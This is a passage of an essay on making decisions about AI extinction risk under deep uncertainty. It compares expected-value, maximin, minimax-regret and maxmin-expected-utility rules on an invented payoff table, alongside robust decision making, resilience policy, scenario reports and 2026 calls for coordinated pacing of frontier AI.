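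He argued that people can't avoid upheaval, because the calm period is ending anyway and there is "no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table". They can only choose whether to get something in return. This was his answer to an objection he expected from readers, that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He thought AI could make intelligence cheap, help with other existential risks and prolong American leadership. If the United States waited, it might face a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he saw no prospect of international cooperation. He still supported alignment research and had funded some through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. In May, on EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he added that people worried about AI were too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state to reduce an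 uncertain risk.

### Whether uncertainty favours either side

Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* gives a name to the inference from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine", and tries to find a version of Cowen's argument that avoids it.

Perhaps Cowen meant that hardly anything could kill all of humanity, so anyone who expects AI to do it needs a strong argument. Alexander asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. There are no past cases to compare it with, yet few people would conclude that the ship was harmless. With AI, he thought, people can find a reference class that supports either a low or a high risk. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, which suggests a risk near 0%. But by Alexander's account, a more intelligent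 human species has appeared about a dozen times and wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a risk near 100%.

Cowen may instead have meant that extinction is only one of very many possible futures, but listing more futures doesn't reduce the risk, just as thinking of more reasons for the starship's visit wouldn't make the starship safer. If a hundred possible futures each have a probability of 1% and everyone dies in thirty of them, the risk of extinction is 30%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a related point in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*. He thought that most outcomes are terrible by his values once the intelligence shaping the world is no longer human, so one can reject many of the detailed stories and still expect a bad result. His claim is also a forecast and needs its own defence, but it shows how a bad result can be likely even when each story of how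 it happens is unlikely.

Alexander put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%. He also wrote that someone totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it 50%. That figure comes from giving each possibility an equal share, and the size of the share depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. His own objection to counting scenarios therefore applies to it.

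Uncertainty therefore doesn't generally favour either side. One reader of Mowshowitz's post pointed out that radical uncertainty about AI's safety should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. Such uncertainty is a reason to move away from estimates of one in a million as well as 99%.

Alexander hardly addressed Cowen's argument that slowing down AI would be no better than carrying on, which could hold even if AI is dangerous. But the argument depends on Cowen's forecasts that AI would help with other existential risks, that American companies would keep their lead if they carried on, and that governments would fail to cooperate. He could fairly call the forecast about the American lead short-term, but the one about other existential risks concerns the later effects of a radical technology, which he had said nobody can predict.

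Bostrom raised a more general difficulty in 1998, when he argued against including unpredictability in the definition of the Singularity. If nobody can foresee how present actions will affect the world after the Singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make it go well. Cowen's grants for alignment research would be pointless, and so would slowing down AI development for safety. People who believed this could base their choices only on effects they expect before the Singularity, such as new medicines or lost jobs.

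Bostrom's objection shows that few people believe in total unpredictability when they act. Vinge himself wrote that year that a slow transition "would be ever so much safer", and that he hoped for one. The objection doesn't prove that the future is predictable, since the future might still be beyond anyone's influence.

### One decision under three rules

Decision theorists have proposed rules for choosing without probabilities. The table applies them to a simplified choice between proceeding with AI and slowing down. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

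| Action | AI is benign | AI is dangerous | A rival gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −100 | −10 |
| Slow | 60 | −20 | −150 |

Suppose at first that only the benign and dangerous states are possible, and let *p* be the probability of danger. The expected value of proceeding is

100(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 100 − 200*p*,

and that of slowing is

60(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 60 − 80*p*.

Slowing is better if *p* is above one third, so a rough range for *p* can be enough to decide. Someone torn between 5% and 15% should proceed, and someone torn between 40% and 90% should slow down.

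Someone who can't even say whether the probability of danger is above or below one third might use maximin, which means choosing the action with the best worst case. The worst case is −100 for proceeding and −20 for slowing down, so she slows down.

She could also minimize her maximum regret. Regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best action would have in the same state. Slowing leaves her 40 worse off than proceeding if AI is benign, and proceeding leaves her 80 worse off than slowing if it is dangerous. These are the largest possible regrets for each action, so she again slows down.

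Suppose we add a state in which slowing lets a rival, perhaps a less careful company or a hostile government, take the lead. The worst case for slowing is then −150, compared with −100 for proceeding, and its largest regret is 140, compared with 80. Under both rules, she should now proceed, although she has learned nothing about how dangerous AI is or how likely the rival is to overtake her.

Adding the rival state changes the recommendation much less abruptly under expected value. Without the rival state, slowing is better once the probability of danger exceeds 33%. That threshold rises to about 34% if the rival state has a probability of 1%, and to about 42% if it has a probability of 10%. Maximin and minimax regret give a listed state with a probability of one in a billion as much weight as any other. Cowen's supporters can therefore change the recommendation in their favor by listing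 the rival state, and their opponents can reverse it by listing a future in which proceeding has a value of −1,000. To prevent this, somebody has to decide which states are too unlikely to list, which requires a judgment of probability.

### The worst expected value in a range

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out a rule called maxmin expected utility for people who have a range of probabilities. For each action, a person calculates the expected value under every probability in her range and keeps the lowest result. She then chooses the action whose lowest result is highest. Sir Percy used this rule when he refused to bet on his coin, and it also explains the usual choices from Ellsberg's urn.

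Suppose only the benign and dangerous states are possible, and she puts the probability of danger between 10% and 50%. Across that range, the expected value of proceeding falls from 80 to 0, and that of slowing falls from 52 to 20. Slowing has the higher minimum, so she slows down. If her range is 10% to 30%, the minimum is 40 for proceeding and 36 for slowing, so she proceeds. The rule gives the same answer as expected value when the range is a single number, and it becomes maximin when the range is 0% to 100%.

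With all three states, whether she should slow down depends on how likely the rival state could be. If danger could be as likely as 50%, she should slow down if the rival state's probability can't exceed 20%, and proceed if it can. This improves on maximin because a remote possibility no longer determines the choice by itself. But she has to judge how high each probability could reasonably go, and people who agree about the most likely figures may disagree about these limits.

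### Plans that work in many futures

Often the best response is to look for a third action. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, developed a method for this called robust decision making. Analysts start with a plan and a computer model, run the model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, and look for the conditions under which the plan fails. If they can, they change the plan to cope with those conditions, or add a signal that managers can use to decide when to switch to another plan. Finally, they ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be to justify something more expensive.

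Lempert and colleagues used the method to test a southern California water agency's plan. The plan did badly mainly if the region became drier, less rain soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced the water the agency could import. The agency could watch for those conditions without first agreeing on the odds of a drier climate.

A similar plan for AI might be to continue developing it while building the means to slow down quickly. If this plan has a value of 90 if AI is benign, −40 if it is dangerous and −20 if a rival gains, it has the best worst case of the three actions and the smallest maximum regret. With only the benign and dangerous states, it also has the highest expected value when the probability of danger is between about 14% and 60%. Most people arguing about the decision could then support the same plan.

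But the figure of −40 assumes that people will notice the danger in time. If they don't, they suffer the full loss plus the burden of preparations they never used, so the plan's payoff is perhaps −110. The plan is then worse than proceeding in every state. If the probability of danger is 25% and there is no rival, preparing is better than proceeding only if the chance of a timely warning is above 57%. People considering the plan therefore have less need to know how dangerous AI is, but they also need to know how suddenly the danger would appear.

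Robust decision making also depends on the model. A plan that fails in 5% of the runs doesn't have a 5% chance of failing, because the analysts chose which assumptions to try and how often. Analysts planning a water supply can at least simulate rainfall and pipes. For AI, they could use growth models to simulate many speeds of progress, but nobody has a comparable model of what a superhuman system would do, so the runs would probably leave out the most important failures.

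### Vinge's symptoms

Vinge used scenarios more informally. In a talk to computer professionals (*Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*), he advised against trusting any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection. He suggested working out several credible futures, watching for symptoms of each, and perhaps preventing some of them. He admitted this wouldn't cover every surprise, but hoped it would leave people more flexible than relying on one vision.

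Vinge's four scenarios were a collapse of computing, a levelling off in which people live with old software forever, the Singularity, and a police state run through computers. He described them as marking out "some extremes of the probability space", so he didn't think scenarios had replaced probabilities. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), he still called the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. Among futures without a Singularity, he considered repeated cycles of disaster and recovery much more plausible than a long golden age.

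Vinge's list of symptoms is the most useful part of the method. In 1998 he imagined that the Singularity might never happen because of "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Failed software projects would be only a weak symptom of this, because he expected some spectacular failures even on the way to the Singularity. He thought programming methods would be a better sign. He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if people kept building software by ordinary engineering, but he thought the Singularity was probably on its way if the most powerful systems came from unpredictable, biological methods.

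Vinge named two further symptoms of an approaching Singularity. The most effective research organizations would no longer be short of scientists and engineers, and technology would cause lasting unemployment rather than just move jobs between industries. In his 2007 talk, he listed symptoms of the opposite outcome, which he called the "Age of Failed Dreams". Large automation projects would fail, companies would stop buying faster chips because nobody could put them to use, and hardware progress would stall before reaching any physical limit.

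So far the symptoms are mixed but lean towards the Singularity. Developers train today's language models instead of programming their behaviour line by line, much as Vinge described. AI does a growing share of the research at Anthropic, though people still direct it. But lasting unemployment had not appeared by May 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan noted that month, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), that the American unemployment rate was below 5%.

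A symptom is informative only if it is more likely in one scenario than in another. For this reason, Vinge distrusted failed software projects as a symptom, though he gave no probabilities for his symptoms.

Symptoms also have to appear early enough to be useful. After the 2007 talk, somebody asked how much time would pass between machines being able to exterminate people and being wise enough to keep them alive. Vinge answered, "About four hours." Perhaps he was joking, but a planner who took the answer literally would have to act on earlier, weaker symptoms.

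Vinge wanted more than scenarios for the gravest uncertainties, such as how well civilization recovers from disasters. He complained that humanity has only one history to learn from, whereas doctors can follow thousands of patients, as in the Framingham study of heart disease. He proposed building self-sufficient settlements in space, whose separate histories people could eventually compare. This would supply the missing frequencies, but it would take centuries, too long to help anyone making decisions about AI this decade.

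### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think probabilities of AI catastrophe are too weak to guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they instead recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong. They think a compromise between the two camps wouldn't work, because restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power, while releasing models openly would spread that power but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

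They put most of their hope in resilience, the ability of a society to absorb shocks and limit the damage. They divide policies for it into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, through research on risks, transparency from developers and technical expertise in government;
- direct measures such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers;
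- spreading AI widely, through competition, open models and several independent regulators.

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies, which will help whatever AI turns out to be. The term is slightly too strong, because money spent on one policy isn't available for another, but a ban would sacrifice much more. Some people who reject their view of AI still accept much of their advice, as they should if the policies are robust. *AI is not normal technology*, for example, grants that their policy conclusions may be correct, but mostly for the opposite reason, that AI is abnormal and defences must keep up.

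Unlike the others, the fourth group could make a superintelligence harder to control, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit. They still recommend pursuing it cautiously while preparing to change course. That makes sense only if they think an uncontrollable superintelligence is fairly unlikely, or expect to see it coming.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 until more measurements resolved the question. But the astronomers had years to spare, and waiting did not make the asteroid more dangerous. With AI, the answer might come too late, so anyone who recommends gathering evidence first is assuming there is enough time to do it.

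In the 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan apply the argument to cyberattacks and biological weapons. They want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their software, and to have companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. Screening helps whether or not an attacker used AI, so it requires no forecast about AI. They think restricting access to the best models can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months. This estimate is itself a forecast, and the case for putting resilience first would be weaker if the delay were ten years.

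They concede that resilience has a political disadvantage, because it requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to act, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. A more basic limit is that a society can recover only from a disaster that leaves survivors, so resilience helps against extinction only to the extent that it keeps a disaster from killing everyone.

### Scenarios without odds, and calls to slow down

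Official reports now often describe several futures without saying how likely each is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which summarizes research for governments, uses four scenarios for the years to 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The scenarios come from *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, which judged all four plausible. The safety report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026*.

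In the first scenario, AI systems in 2030 can quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but they still make things up and need a good deal of human help. The report describes possible causes, such as a shortage of computing power or a sharp drop in investment. A government can use such a description to check whether its plans would work if progress levelled off as well as if it sped up.

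Calling these four scenarios "plausible" is still a judgment of likelihood, because it separates them from others the OECD could have included. The word is vague enough to cover both 5% and 60%. Some readers may give each scenario a 25% probability, though nothing in the analysis supports that. METR found faster progress at Anthropic in October, which should make a stall seem less likely than it did in February, but readers can't tell how much less likely from a list without probabilities.

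In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause. Willison reports on his technology blog that the signatories, who include the head of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, were worried about intense competition combined with AI that does AI research.

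Their request gives no probability of catastrophe and doesn't need a precise one. They are asking for something close to the plan of carrying on while building the means to slow down quickly, which is worth following over a wide range of probabilities. The plan does assume that dangerous acceleration is likely enough to justify the expense, and that the acceleration will leave time to use the tools. *Radical Optionality*, which also recommends keeping options open under "profound uncertainty", states such an assumption openly. It begins from a "real possibility" that within ten years AI will transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

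In September the state lawmakers behind three American AI safety laws went further. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately, and wrote that such coordinated efforts are "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". "Likely" expresses a probability, but they gave no figure in that argument. Hubinger's estimate that month, above 10%, is more exact than anything in either appeal, but a reader could support both and still think his number far too high or far too low.

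Both groups want companies to slow down together because of the rival in the table's last column. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. If the others race, a company that slows loses its lead and the danger remains. If the others slow, a company can gain by racing. So each may race even if all would prefer that everyone slowed down.

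An enforceable agreement would change the payoffs. In the table, slowing has a payoff of −150 if a rival gains. If an agreement raised that above −90, both maximin and minimax regret would again favour slowing over proceeding. The agreement would only have to limit the damage, not stop the rival completely. The employees' statement, quoted in Fortune (2026), says the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier. The employees thought governments could develop those tools together, whereas Cowen had written in 2023 that no international cooperation was available. Anyone choosing between the employees' advice and Cowen's needs an opinion on how likely such an agreement is, even without one on the probability of extinction.
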